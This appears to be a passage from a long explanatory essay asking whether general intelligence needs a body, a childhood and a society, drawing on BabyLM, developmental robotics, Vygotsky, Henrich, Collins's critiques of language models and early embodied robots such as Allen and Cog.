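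Byte counts are also a poor measure of what anyone can learn. On LeCun's lower figure, a baby who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives about seven billion bytes, the same as a baby who spends the hour at the zoo. LeCun answers that a system learns by finding such repetition and using it to predict what comes next. But children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason, so a large amount of visual data can't be what allows people to learn language from so few words.

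### Training on a child's share

Researchers have also tried training language models on no more words than a child hears. The BabyLM competition, run since 2023, limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words in its two main tracks. At 15,000 words a day, a child would take almost two years to hear the smaller amount and about 18 years to hear the larger.

The early results were better than many people expected. The organisers reported that, on the competition's tests, the winning models of 2023 outperformed models trained on trillions of words. These tests are fairly narrow, and a model can do well on them without being able to do office work. Many of them check whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "The keys are on the table", than to an incorrect one, such as "The keys is on the table".

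The small models also have some advantages over a child. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants may train their models on the text up to ten times, with no limit on computing power. The text also doesn't have to be the sort of language children hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text supplied for the first competition was plausible input for a child.

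More childlike training has so far helped less than one might expect. *BabyBabelLM* cites a study which found that training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar in English, French or German. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that the competition has since added a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to produce a communicative model.

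The entry that did best on language tasks in the 2025 competition's 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its designers changed which words they hid as training went on. For 2026, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues have added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026), which should show whether the methods work beyond English.

Other researchers use video from cameras that young children wear on their heads. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child. The network learned which words tended to go with which sights. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) says the study showed that a network can learn links between words and objects from what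 an infant sees and hears, but that it is still unclear how robust and general such learning is.

Newer projects use BabyView, a much larger collection of such recordings. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a model trained to predict video from 868 hours of it, mostly from 34 children between five months and three years old. Researchers can test this model by changing its input slightly and seeing how its prediction changes. If they nudge the handle of a cup and the model predicts that the whole cup will move, it has treated the cup as one object. The paper also describes a version trained on 132 hours from a single child, equal to only about 11 days of waking time.

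These models are in much the same position as the kitten in the carriage. A toddler decides where to go and what to pick up, and the models only get the resulting video. If the models still learn a lot about objects, that will count against the claim that a learner must act for itself. It won't show that nobody has to act, since the video is useful partly because a curious child was pointing the camera.

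The BabyLM results suggest that models could learn at least grammar from much less text than developers normally use. Developers use trillions of words because the words are available and more of them make a model better at almost everything. Inefficient learning therefore makes training more expensive, but it does not stop models from learning what people have written down. Developers pay the extra expense only once because they can copy the trained model.

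The problem is more serious when there is little to learn from. There is no large body of text about how a particular hospital ward works, but a new nurse learns it in a few weeks. A system that could not do the same would lack an ability that people use in ordinary jobs, however much it had read beforehand. Experiments on continual learning have not yet produced a model that learns a job this way.

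### Robots that play

Researchers in developmental robotics try to build machines that acquire their abilities roughly as children do. They start from the idea that a body plays an integral part in how thinking develops, according to the survey *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella and colleagues, 2003). The field's best-known machine is the iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. European researchers designed it so that laboratories could share their results.

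One iCub experiment grew out of a task that Smith and Gasser describe. An experimenter lets a toddler play with one new toy on the left and another on the right, then hides each toy in a container. She looks into one container and says, "I see a dax in here." Later she brings out both toys and asks for the dax. Two-year-olds usually choose correctly, even though the toy was hidden when they heard the word. Smith and Gasser think the children connect both the toy and the word with the same place, which is simpler than working out what the experimenter meant. Children still choose correctly if the experimenter puts the toys away and says the word while looking at the bare left or right side of the table.

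In 2015, Anthony Morse, Linda Smith and others had an iCub robot learn the names of toys. The robot linked each word to a toy through the position of its body as it turned to look, so the researchers predicted that a change of posture partway through would break the link. When they tested infants, those who sat for one part of the task and stood for the other also failed to learn the word. The robot's body helped the researchers discover something about children. But it doesn't follow that a machine needs to use a body to link words and toys, since a program could store the word and the toy's location in a table.

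Other researchers have worked on Smith and Gasser's advice to explore. A robot that only seeks surprises would get stuck in front of a television showing static, which it can never learn to predict. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues therefore rewarded a robot for getting better at predicting. If e(t) is its average error at time t, its reward for an activity is

r = e(earlier) − e(now)

The robot's error on static might be 9 both before and after, so the reward is 0. Its error on a blank wall might be 0 both times, which also gives 0. If its error on a rattle falls from 8 to 5, the reward is 3, so the robot keeps playing with the rattle until it has nothing more to learn.

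In 2007, Oudeyer's group put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with objects it could bite or hit and another robot that answered its sounds. The dog went from moving randomly to trying one kind of action at a time, and then to using each action on the objects it suited. No one had programmed these stages, which supports Smith and Gasser's view that a learner can find its own tasks. The experiment also shows that a digital computer can have a simple form of curiosity.

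Developmental robots have so far learned skills such as reaching, using a small vocabulary and handling a few toys. Nobody seems to have taken one from a newborn's abilities to those of a schoolchild. The approach may be wrong, or the projects may have been too short, since motors wear out and research grants end after a few years. The systems that have come closest to adult abilities in language and mathematics were developed in a different way.

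### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), argue that developers have already used most of the best human data, and that a system that imitates people will struggle to discover things people don't know. They suggest that an AI trained to imitate people from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits.

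"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, which could last for years. They should act in the world as well as chat, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Their rewards should come from results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam marks. At present, human raters often judge an answer before anyone has tried it.

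Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced about 100 million more by trying ideas and having another program check them. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. It won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had started from human games and defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

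This evidence supports the claim that a learner should act, but not that it needs a living body or a childhood. AlphaProof learns without touching anything, and AlphaGo Zero shows that, at least in Go, a learner can skip learning from people and end up stronger.

But both programs could practise millions of times and find out immediately whether they had succeeded. A trainee nurse can't practise on a million patients, and a manager may wait a year to learn whether it was a mistake to hire someone. Simulations can speed this up if they are accurate enough. Without them, a machine that depends on its own experience may need something rather like a childhood, because it can learn only as fast as real events unfold.

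### What evolution had already done

A foal can usually stand within an hour or two of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. An animal can therefore have a complicated bodily skill through evolution, without needing a childhood to learn it.

Human babies also start with more than their behavior shows. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals learn so quickly because evolution has already shaped their brains. A language model, by contrast, starts training with random weights. Comparing the model's 27 trillion words with the child's 22 million is therefore misleading, because the model's training has to supply some of what the child inherits as well as what the child learns.

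It is possible to put a rough upper limit on how much information a child inherits in its genes. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so each letter takes two bits:

3 billion × 2 / 8 = 750 million bytes

A phone can store the human genome many times over. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify individually, so the genome must mostly contain rules for growing a brain and for learning.

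This makes it more plausible that engineers could supply what evolution did, either by designing it or by training a model on large amounts of data. It could still be difficult, because even a short set of rules can be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. The genome also does nothing without a cell to read it and, in humans, a womb.

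Supporters of embodiment partly accept this reply. Paolo and colleagues suggest that LLMs could give an embodied agent a starting point, much as inheritance gives newborns expectations about the world. On that view, the agent would still need to learn from its own experience, but it could begin with more knowledge than any baby has.

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, report on a workshop on whether LLMs should have a phase like early childhood. They object that developers correct a model's behaviour only after it has done most of its learning, while children learn about the world and how to behave at the same time. They say the usual method is inefficient and makes models inflexible. If so, a childhood might produce better models. They also hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, mainly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent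 has one.

Pretrained models still depend on childhood indirectly. People wrote most of the training text, and they passed on what they had learned as children, for example by falling off bicycles and quarrelling with their siblings. A model can use these lessons without repeating the experiences, but only if somebody wrote them down.

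## Does general intelligence need a society and a culture?

Much of what people learn from one another is never written down. An apprentice baker learns when dough is ready from an experienced baker who keeps telling her "not yet". Some psychologists, anthropologists and sociologists think that people owe most of their intelligence to exchanges like this, and Turing wrote in 1948 that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. If every general intelligence needs such exchanges, a machine would have to take part in a society as well as read about one.

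A machine can have a culture's products, such as its arithmetic and recipes, without taking part in the culture. Research on people seldom separates the two, because children acquire the products while taking part in the culture.

### Thinking that starts between people

The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, held that a child's higher abilities appear first between people and only later within the child. Pointing was one of his examples. A baby tries to grab a toy that is too far away, and her mother takes this as a request and fetches it. After this has happened many times, the baby holds out her hand as a gesture to her mother instead of trying to grab the toy.

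Vygotsky thought that speech moves inwards in a similar way. Adults tell a small child what to do, then the child gives herself instructions aloud, and eventually she does so silently. When he and his colleagues made a task harder, for instance by leaving out a pencil of the colour a child needed, children talked to themselves almost twice as much. Vygotsky believed that thought and speech begin separately and merge as the child grows up (Wallis, 2026, *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*).

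Vygotsky also objected to testing children only on what they can do alone. Suppose two children can each solve problems meant for eight-year-olds. With a few hints, one solves problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other gets no further than those for nine-year-olds. He called the gap between solo and assisted performance the zone of proximal development. It is four years for the first child and one year for the second, a difference that a test taken alone would not show.

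In the early 1930s his colleague Alexander Luria went to Central Asia to study how schooling changes the way people reason. Wallis retells the story of an illiterate peasant. An experimenter showed him a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which of them could be called by the same word. The man would not leave out the log. When the experimenter said that the other three were tools, he answered that tools are no good without wood.

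Luria's group concluded that people learn to sort things into abstract categories. The peasant they questioned may just have thought the question was silly. Even if Luria was right, the peasant lacked one way of thinking that schools teach, and he probably had others that the experimenter lacked, such as knowing which log would split. His culture had shaped his intelligence, but his case isn't evidence of what a person with no culture would be like.

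### Toddlers and apes

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks people differ from other apes mainly in what he calls shared intentionality. For example, two people folding a sheet share a goal, and each keeps track of the other's part. *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021) points out that infants with very little language can already guess what someone is trying to do and offer to help.

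In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and their colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between cups, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social tests, such as copying how someone had opened a tube, the children got about 74% right and the apes between 33% and 36%.

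At an age when children are no better than chimpanzees at tasks involving objects, they are already far better at learning from others. That fits the idea that people later outperform chimpanzees because of what others teach them. Critics objected that the children interacted with an adult of their own species and the apes did not, which could account for some of the difference.

### Knowledge that no one worked out alone

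In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills were starving in the Australian interior, in a place where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They had learned from the Yandruwandha to make flour from a fern called nardoo. They ate plenty of it but grew weaker, probably because they left out steps that stop an enzyme in the plant from destroying vitamin B1. Both men died, but their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha, who knew how to prepare nardoo safely without knowing about vitamins.

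The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans do well because each generation keeps what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. Researchers call this cumulative culture, or the cultural ratchet. Learning from others isn't enough to produce it. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) notes that many species learn socially but show no ratchet, and that there is no agreed explanation for why the human ratchet is so strong.

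Henrich had earlier suggested, in 2004, that the size of the group matters. In his model, N people all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, so now and then a learner does better than the teacher. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is 4 and β is 1, skill grows only when ln N is more than about 3.42, which requires at least 31 people. A harder craft, with an α of 7 and the same β, requires at least 616. A small group can therefore lose a difficult skill even if nobody in it has become less clever. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seemed to have given up bone tools and fishing. Other researchers dispute both the history and the importance of population size.

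A company can copy a model's weights exactly, so it doesn't need hundreds of learners to preserve a skill. But exact copying also never improves a skill by accident, so improvements have to come from further training or from people.

### Fixing a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the American anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a navy ship found its position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings down, and a plotter drew a line on the chart for each one. The ship was where the lines crossed. No sailor did the whole job, and the chart contained the work of surveyors the crew would never meet. Hutchins concluded that the team and its instruments could do things that no member could do alone, which makes the team a good example of situated cognition.

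One day the main compass failed. The team then had to work out each bearing by adding four numbers:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The compass heading is the ship's direction as shown by its magnetic compass. Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own iron, variation is the difference between magnetic and true north, and the relative bearing is the landmark's direction measured from the bow. The sailors improvised at first, but after a few dozen bearings they had settled on an efficient way to divide the work of adding these numbers, which none of them had planned.

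Hutchins's study of sailors shows how much people depend on tools and colleagues. If a team can be cleverer than its members, it seems unfair to require a machine to work alone. Tools and colleagues are also among the easier things to give a computer, since a program can use charts, calculators and other programs.

### Collins against Dreyfus

The sociologist Harry Collins, who reviewed Dreyfus's book in 1996, agreed with him that intelligence needs tacit knowledge but disagreed about how people acquire it. In the review, he complained that Dreyfus credited each individual with what belongs to the group. Dreyfus thought you don't understand surgery unless you can tell thousands of different cuts apart. Collins (2007), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, answered that by spending long enough among surgeons, someone could learn to talk fluently about surgery, including what the cuts are for,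 without being able to recognise one.

Collins called this ability interactional expertise, and he tested his own. He had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In 2006 he and a physicist answered the same seven questions about the field, and nine specialists read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which set was the physicist's, and two took Collins for the physicist. He and his colleagues also found that colour-blind people, who had heard others talk about colour all their lives, could pass in writing for people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch usually failed to pass as having it, presumably because they had heard much less talk about it.

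In *The New Orthodoxy* (2008), Collins accepts that human language would be different if humans had different bodies. But he thinks an individual needs only enough of a body to take part in conversation, perhaps a brain, a larynx and ears, and he cites Madeleine as support. A machine would therefore need very little body but extensive social contact. He predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test until somebody found a way to embed it in social life.

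The philosopher Evan Selinger thought that Collins was attacking a position Dreyfus didn't hold. In *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence* (2008), he denies that Dreyfus was criticising every possible form of AI. Collins replied that he had taken Dreyfus's titles at face value, which is understandable because one of them is "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent".

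Collins's best example is cycling. Balancing on a bicycle is the same task everywhere, and engineers have built machines that do it. Riding in traffic also requires knowing how people in the local country behave on the road, and Collins wrote that no foreseeable machine could pick this up. Driverless taxis have since carried passengers through busy streets in several cities. Engineers have to prepare them for each new place, and staff help remotely when a car gets stuck, so the cars haven't joined a society of drivers, but they can still drive among its members.

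The imitation games also show less about machines than about people. Collins already had a childhood, a body and a university education when he met his first gravitational-wave physicist. His success shows that a person can learn a specialist culture by talking, but not that talking could have supplied what he already had.

### Starting with the internet

Language models are awkward for Collins's argument because they learned to converse without anyone bringing them up. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, says that they succeed because they come closer to human socialisation than earlier programs did. In his view, they still lack its early stages. Children learn to speak and to tell right from wrong at home, then learn to read at school, and later pick up the language of a trade. A language model skips the first stage, starting with written language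 and reading text of every kind.

Collins thinks early childhood matters because families expose children to a narrow range of views. A baby hears the same few people call the same thing a rattle every day. He speculates that this teaches children that the world is stable and that statements can be true. The internet, by contrast, offers many conflicting opinions at once. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his, but one didn't seem to exist and two had altered titles of books by other people.

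Collins argues that a machine's lack of consciousness does not explain its failure to form a stable picture of the world. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who meets the world only through the internet. He expects that this child, though conscious, would not form a stable picture either.

Developers pay people to rate a model's answers, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. He compares the developers to surrogate parents who arrive late. He thinks a machine would have to grow up in an ordinary family to acquire a moral sense like ours. For that it would need to understand speech and recognise objects, and he believes future technology could manage both, so engineers might be able to meet his requirement.

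Nobody has tested Collins's account of how babies acquire the idea of truth. A referee also told him that a newer version of ChatGPT had not made the same mistakes about his books. Collins answered that a real improvement would be interesting once somebody explained the mechanism. It is reasonable to ask a company for that explanation, but a model that learned to keep its facts straight without a family would count against his theory even if nobody could explain how it did so.

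### A goat after the apocalypse

Even a language model that had read everything would miss what experts say only to one another. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who built it from the circuit diagram tended to put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had been around a working laser hung the capacitor upside down above the electrode, as its makers did. This kept one wire short, though people didn't generally understand and describe why that mattered until later.

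Collins and Thorne infer that models do well on problems whose solutions people have written down and fail on new ones. They tested this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. The car is in A with probability 1/3 and in B with probability 2/3, so the contestant should switch.

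One study changed the Monty Hall problem so that the players are survivors of an apocalypse, who may prefer a goat, which gives milk, to a car with no petrol. A survivor who wants the goat should stay with her first choice, door A, which hides a goat with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 for door B. In April 2025, all 20 models tested recommended switching, and none considered that the goat might be worth more. All ten people whose answers the study counted did consider this.

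The comparison was not quite fair. Collins and Thorne left out four of their 14 human replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original puzzle. They had also just explained the usual solution to the people, who may have guessed that the new detail mattered. Two of the ten wrongly said the odds were even. Still, 20 to nil is a large difference, and this sort of mistake would matter in a job.

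Collins and Thorne's result is better supported than their explanation of it. They expect later models to give the human answer because their own paper will have supplied it, so they can attribute any failure to a lack of socialisation and any success to somebody having written the answer down. One of their own examples fits this less well. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a version of the puzzle in which the doors were made of glass. Once it could solve that version, Collins tried opaque doors and goats that left droppings on the way into their boxes. ChatGPT coped perfectly, and he and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". A better test would use many new puzzles, keep them unpublished, and give people and models the same instructions.

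### A library or a pupil

Other researchers reject the question of how well a language model has been socialised, because they don't think a model is the kind of thing that can join a society. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print, libraries and markets. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know without knowing anything itself. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper, calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

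They contrast this with what people and other animals do. An intelligent agent acts on a changing world, revises its beliefs and thinks up new goals. If nobody did this, there would be nothing worth passing on. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not do it too, but they deny that enlarging present models will produce such a machine. *AI as Social Technology* (2026) calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

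Comparing a language model to a library explains well where the model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show that a cultural technology can't also be an agent. A storyteller, for example, passes on other people's stories and also has plans of her own. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik have tested whether models can revise a belief or find a new solution. They asked children, adults and models how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a stove or a round-bottomed teapot. The ruler is the object most associated with compasses, but only the teapot is useful for the task. On problems of this kind, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and GPT-4 about 75% of the time. The children did better, but the gap is smaller than one would expect if GPT-4 were only a library.

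Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and their colleagues proposed in 2022 that machines could absorb culture the way Vygotsky thought children do. Their agents set their own goals and use language to think about them. In an earlier experiment, an agent moved around a simulated playroom while a programmed partner described what the agent had just done, such as growing an animal. The agent then recombined the words it had heard into goals nobody had given it, like growing a plant. It tried food, which works for animals, and eventually found that plants need water. Agents that invented goals this way explored more and coped better with new instructions.

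On this view, language gives a machine a way to use culture for purposes of its own. Recent language models also do something that resembles private speech, another part of Vygotsky's theory. They write out steps before answering, and often write more when a problem is hard, much as the children Vygotsky studied talked to themselves more when a pencil they needed was missing. The resemblance may be shallow, because a child's private speech grows out of conversations with people who know her, whereas developers train models to write out steps by rewarding good answers.

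Wallis takes a position between these. He thinks language models capture "cultural intelligence", the familiar sequences of things people do, but fail at activities they have never taken part in. One AI system recommended putting glue on pizza, which he attributes to its never having tasted glue. Most people who know better haven't tasted pizza with glue on it either, and probably learned not to eat glue because someone stopped them as children.

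Training on a society's writings gives a model much of what a person gets from socialisation, though in a strange order. A child also borrows her language and times tables from other people, so borrowing does little to distinguish the model from her. The clearer difference is that other people keep responding to the child.

### Whose culture

A child grows up in a particular place among particular people, while developers train a language model on whatever text they can collect, much of it in English. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and others put questions from the World Values Survey to GPT models and compared the answers with those of people in 65 countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70.

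In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models' answers with survey answers from 107 countries and territories. By default, the values in the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as someone from a given country or territory brought their answers closer to the local ones for 71% to 81% of places. For the rest, the instruction made no difference or made the match worse. So the models often had information about other cultures that they didn't use until prompted.

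Having one culture's habits doesn't prevent general intelligence, since everyone has them. But people who move to another country soon notice when their habits don't fit, such as where they stand in a lift. A model doesn't have comparable experiences unless its developers arrange them. Farrell and colleagues add that large models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare ones, which could make them worst at small cultures and local customs.

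### Conventions among machines

If models can't easily join human societies, perhaps they can form their own. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether groups of models would agree on a name without being told to.

Each group had 24 agents, all running the same model. In every round two of them, paired at random, each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if not. An agent could see its own last five games, but the instructions did not mention a group. If agents at first choose evenly among ten letters, the chance that two of them match is

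10 × (1/10)² = 1/10

The agents rarely succeeded at first, but then one letter spread until every agent used it. Three of the four models tested reached agreement by about the fifteenth round, counted across the whole group, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly. So did groups choosing from 26 letters, though less uniformly.

Some letters won more often than chance would predict, even where single agents had shown no preference on their first turn. The bias arose from how agents responded to mixed histories of success and failure, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed it. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. A larger minority was needed to overturn a more favoured letter.

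No one decided in advance which letter would win, so these were real conventions in a modest sense. But the researchers supplied the game and the points, and the models had read a great deal about how people coordinate. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) avoids the problem of prior reading by training populations of neural networks that have no human language to learn from. People have also created conventions far more complex than a shared letter. When schools in Managua brought deaf children together from the late 1970s, the children turned the gestures they had used at home into a shared sign language, and younger pupils made its grammar richer.

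Agents would have to improve on what others left them to have a ratchet like Henrich's. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents, and fell among GPT-4o agents. The experiment could not rule out that the newcomers' strategies were drifting in one direction regardless of which agents survived.

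In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including some that could not have constructed a language themselves. This is an important part of what culture does for people, who mostly use things they couldn't have invented. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that cumulative culture arose among agents that faced environmental pressure, had limited mental resources and could reuse artifacts made by others. Hutchins's sailors also relied on such an artifact, a chart that held the work of earlier surveyors.

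*GlossoGen* says only that current models have the "foundations" of cumulative culture, which seems right. The agents also started with thousands of years of human culture in their weights. But they have shown that a group of machines can keep and pass on something new, and critics who think culture can't exist among machines have to explain why this doesn't count as culture.

### Correction, blame and trust

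Members of a society correct one another, hold one another responsible and decide whom to trust, so being a member involves more than knowing what the others know. The philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in support of Dreyfus, complained in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He thought that understanding ordinary language requires caring about things such as one's own reputation.

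Responsibility is the easiest of these to separate from intelligence. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and made the airline pay, a ruling that would have made just as much sense if the chatbot had been far more intelligent.

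Legal standing does not depend on intelligence. Many enslaved people in ancient Rome worked as doctors, teachers and accountants, although the law treated them as property. A limited company can own land, sign contracts and pay fines, although it has no mind. Bakshi uses the common law as an example of knowledge that accumulates, because each judge builds on earlier rulings. Courts would not have to follow a ruling written by a program, even if it were better than any judge's, just as they don't have to follow a law professor's opinion.

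Correction affects what a learner can do. A new nurse who mislabels a sample is soon corrected and rarely repeats the mistake. A model can also receive corrections, from raters during training and from users afterwards. Retaining the users' corrections is again the problem of continual learning, and solving it does not require the model to be a member of a community.

Trust is harder to replace, because people tell trusted colleagues things they tell nobody else. Collins and Thorne observe that language models have no access to the conversations in which physicists decide what to take seriously, partly because physicists don't include them. The new nurse will learn from colleagues in the canteen which consultant to phone at three in the morning. A hospital could record those conversations, but the nurses would probably start having them somewhere else.

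## What has happened when AI was given a body?

Engineers have been connecting computers to arms and wheels since the early 1960s, so part of the dispute about bodies no longer depends on thought experiments. Their robots provide evidence about the irreproducibility claim because they show what sort of body a machine can have. They could also provide evidence about the necessity claim if having a body made a system better at a non-physical task, such as reading a contract.

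### A robot called Allen

Early mobile robots first built a model of the room from sensor data, then used it to plan a route, and only then moved. If someone shifted a chair in the meantime, the plan was out of date.

Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist at MIT, divided the work differently. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), he listed eight abilities, starting with the simplest:

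1. avoid objects
2. wander
3. explore
4. build maps
5. monitor changes
6. identify objects
7. plan changes to the world
8. reason about the behaviour of objects

Each ability was to have its own layer of control, running from the sensors to the motors. Engineers would get one layer working before adding the next, and the lower layers would keep running if a higher one failed.

Brooks tried this on a robot called Allen, which had twelve sonar sensors and a cable to the computer that controlled it. The lowest layer treated every nearby object as if it were pushing the robot away. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then retreated. The second layer chose a new random direction every ten seconds or so. The third picked a distant place and overrode the random directions until Allen got there. If a person stepped into Allen's path, the lowest layer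 steered around them, and the third layer then corrected the course without any information about the person.

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks argued that such a robot needs no detailed internal model, because it can always look at the world again. Many readers thought he rejected all internal models. A later history of the idea, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that he rejected only traditional ones and that a robot could have partial models of the world.

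Allen had three of the eight layers. Herbert, a later robot in Brooks's laboratory, was meant to collect empty drinks cans from offices, but there is no record that it ever did the whole job without a mistake. Higher layers worked by interfering with the insides of lower ones, so a small change to one layer could force engineers to redesign the others.

Brooks had expected reasoning and language to be fairly simple to add once a robot could move and react, since evolution had spent far longer on moving and reacting. His method did not produce the reasoning and language that office work requires, but it did help produce the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. His company, iRobot, sold millions of them.

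### Cog

In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) then proposed a five-year project to build humanoid robots that would learn to think by starting with bodily experience and moving on to increasingly abstract tasks. Following Lakoff and Johnson, they expected the robot to form notions such as up, down, near and far by moving and sensing, before it learned language.

The robot was called Cog. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was on the team, and his paper *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* lists speech and handling objects among Cog's planned abilities. *The cog project* (1999) describes an upper body with 21 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Cog could see, hear and feel touch, and it could sense its balance and the position of its joints.

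According to MIT News' *MIT team is building a humanoid robot*, Cog at four years old could reach for something it saw and copy a researcher's nod or head shake. When the team gave it a new head with quite different mechanics, the same software relearned how to point the eyes at an object. This adaptability is an advantage of learning over programming. But Brian Scassellati, a student on the project, admitted that it wasn't clear which other tasks would become easier now that Cog could reach.

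Cog's reaching did not lead to anything much like abstract thought, and Cog never learned to talk. Later robots that learned as infants do, such as the iCub, stayed at roughly the same level. This is weak evidence against embodiment, because Cog ran on 1990s computers, and language programs of that time also did badly. Brooks and Stein had expected only limited progress. Still, Cog was a direct attempt to get from a body to a mind, and its results don't support the idea that a mind follows naturally from having a body.

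### Legs that walk by themselves

Cog's later arms had springs, so they could swing a little like human arms. Someone putting a carton of milk back in the fridge lets their arm swing like a pendulum rather than steering it through every centimetre.

The Swiss researcher Rolf Pfeifer turned this into a general principle. *Morphological computation for adaptive behavior and cognition* (Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez, 2006) uses the term "morphological computation" for cases in which a body's shape and materials do work that engineers would otherwise give to a controller.

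The best-known example is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope without a motor or a computer. *Self-Organization, Embodiment, and Biologically Inspired Robotics* (Pfeifer, Lungarella and Iida, 2007) explains that its designers choose the leg length, centre of mass and foot shape to suit the slope. Each leg swings forward from the hip, the foot lands, and the body tips over it. Going downhill replaces the energy lost when the foot hits the ground.

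A simple calculation shows how the body can set the timing. If a leg is a uniform rod of length L hanging from the hip, and g is the strength of gravity, a small swing forwards and back takes

T = 2π√(2L / 3g)

A freely swinging leg 0.9 metres long takes about 1.55 seconds to swing forward and back, so the forward swing takes about 0.8 seconds. That would be a slow step for a person, but bending the knee makes it quicker. A controller could compute the timing, but it doesn't have to here because the leg's own mechanics set it.

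Pfeifer's group describes a robot hand whose elastic tendons and soft fingertips similarly simplify control. The controller sends the same "close" command whatever the object is, and the fingers bend to fit. With stiff fingers, the controller would first need data on the object's shape.

The group conceded that nobody had managed to measure how much computation a body does. In *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017), Vincent Müller and Matej Hoffmann argue that most bodies in these examples make control or perception easier without computing anything. They accept a few cases as real computation, in which engineers feed a signal into a physical object and read off an answer from how it responds.

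Müller and Hoffmann seem to be right that a body can guide movement without calculating anything, as a slide does when a child goes down it. Whether or not we call this computation, the shape of a robot's body changes what its controller has to do, and engineers can design bodies that make use of this. When they added motors to a passive walker, a machine that walks down slopes without power, it soon learned to walk on flat ground too. It learned only to walk, so this is little evidence about tasks such as planning a budget.

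### Moravec's paradox

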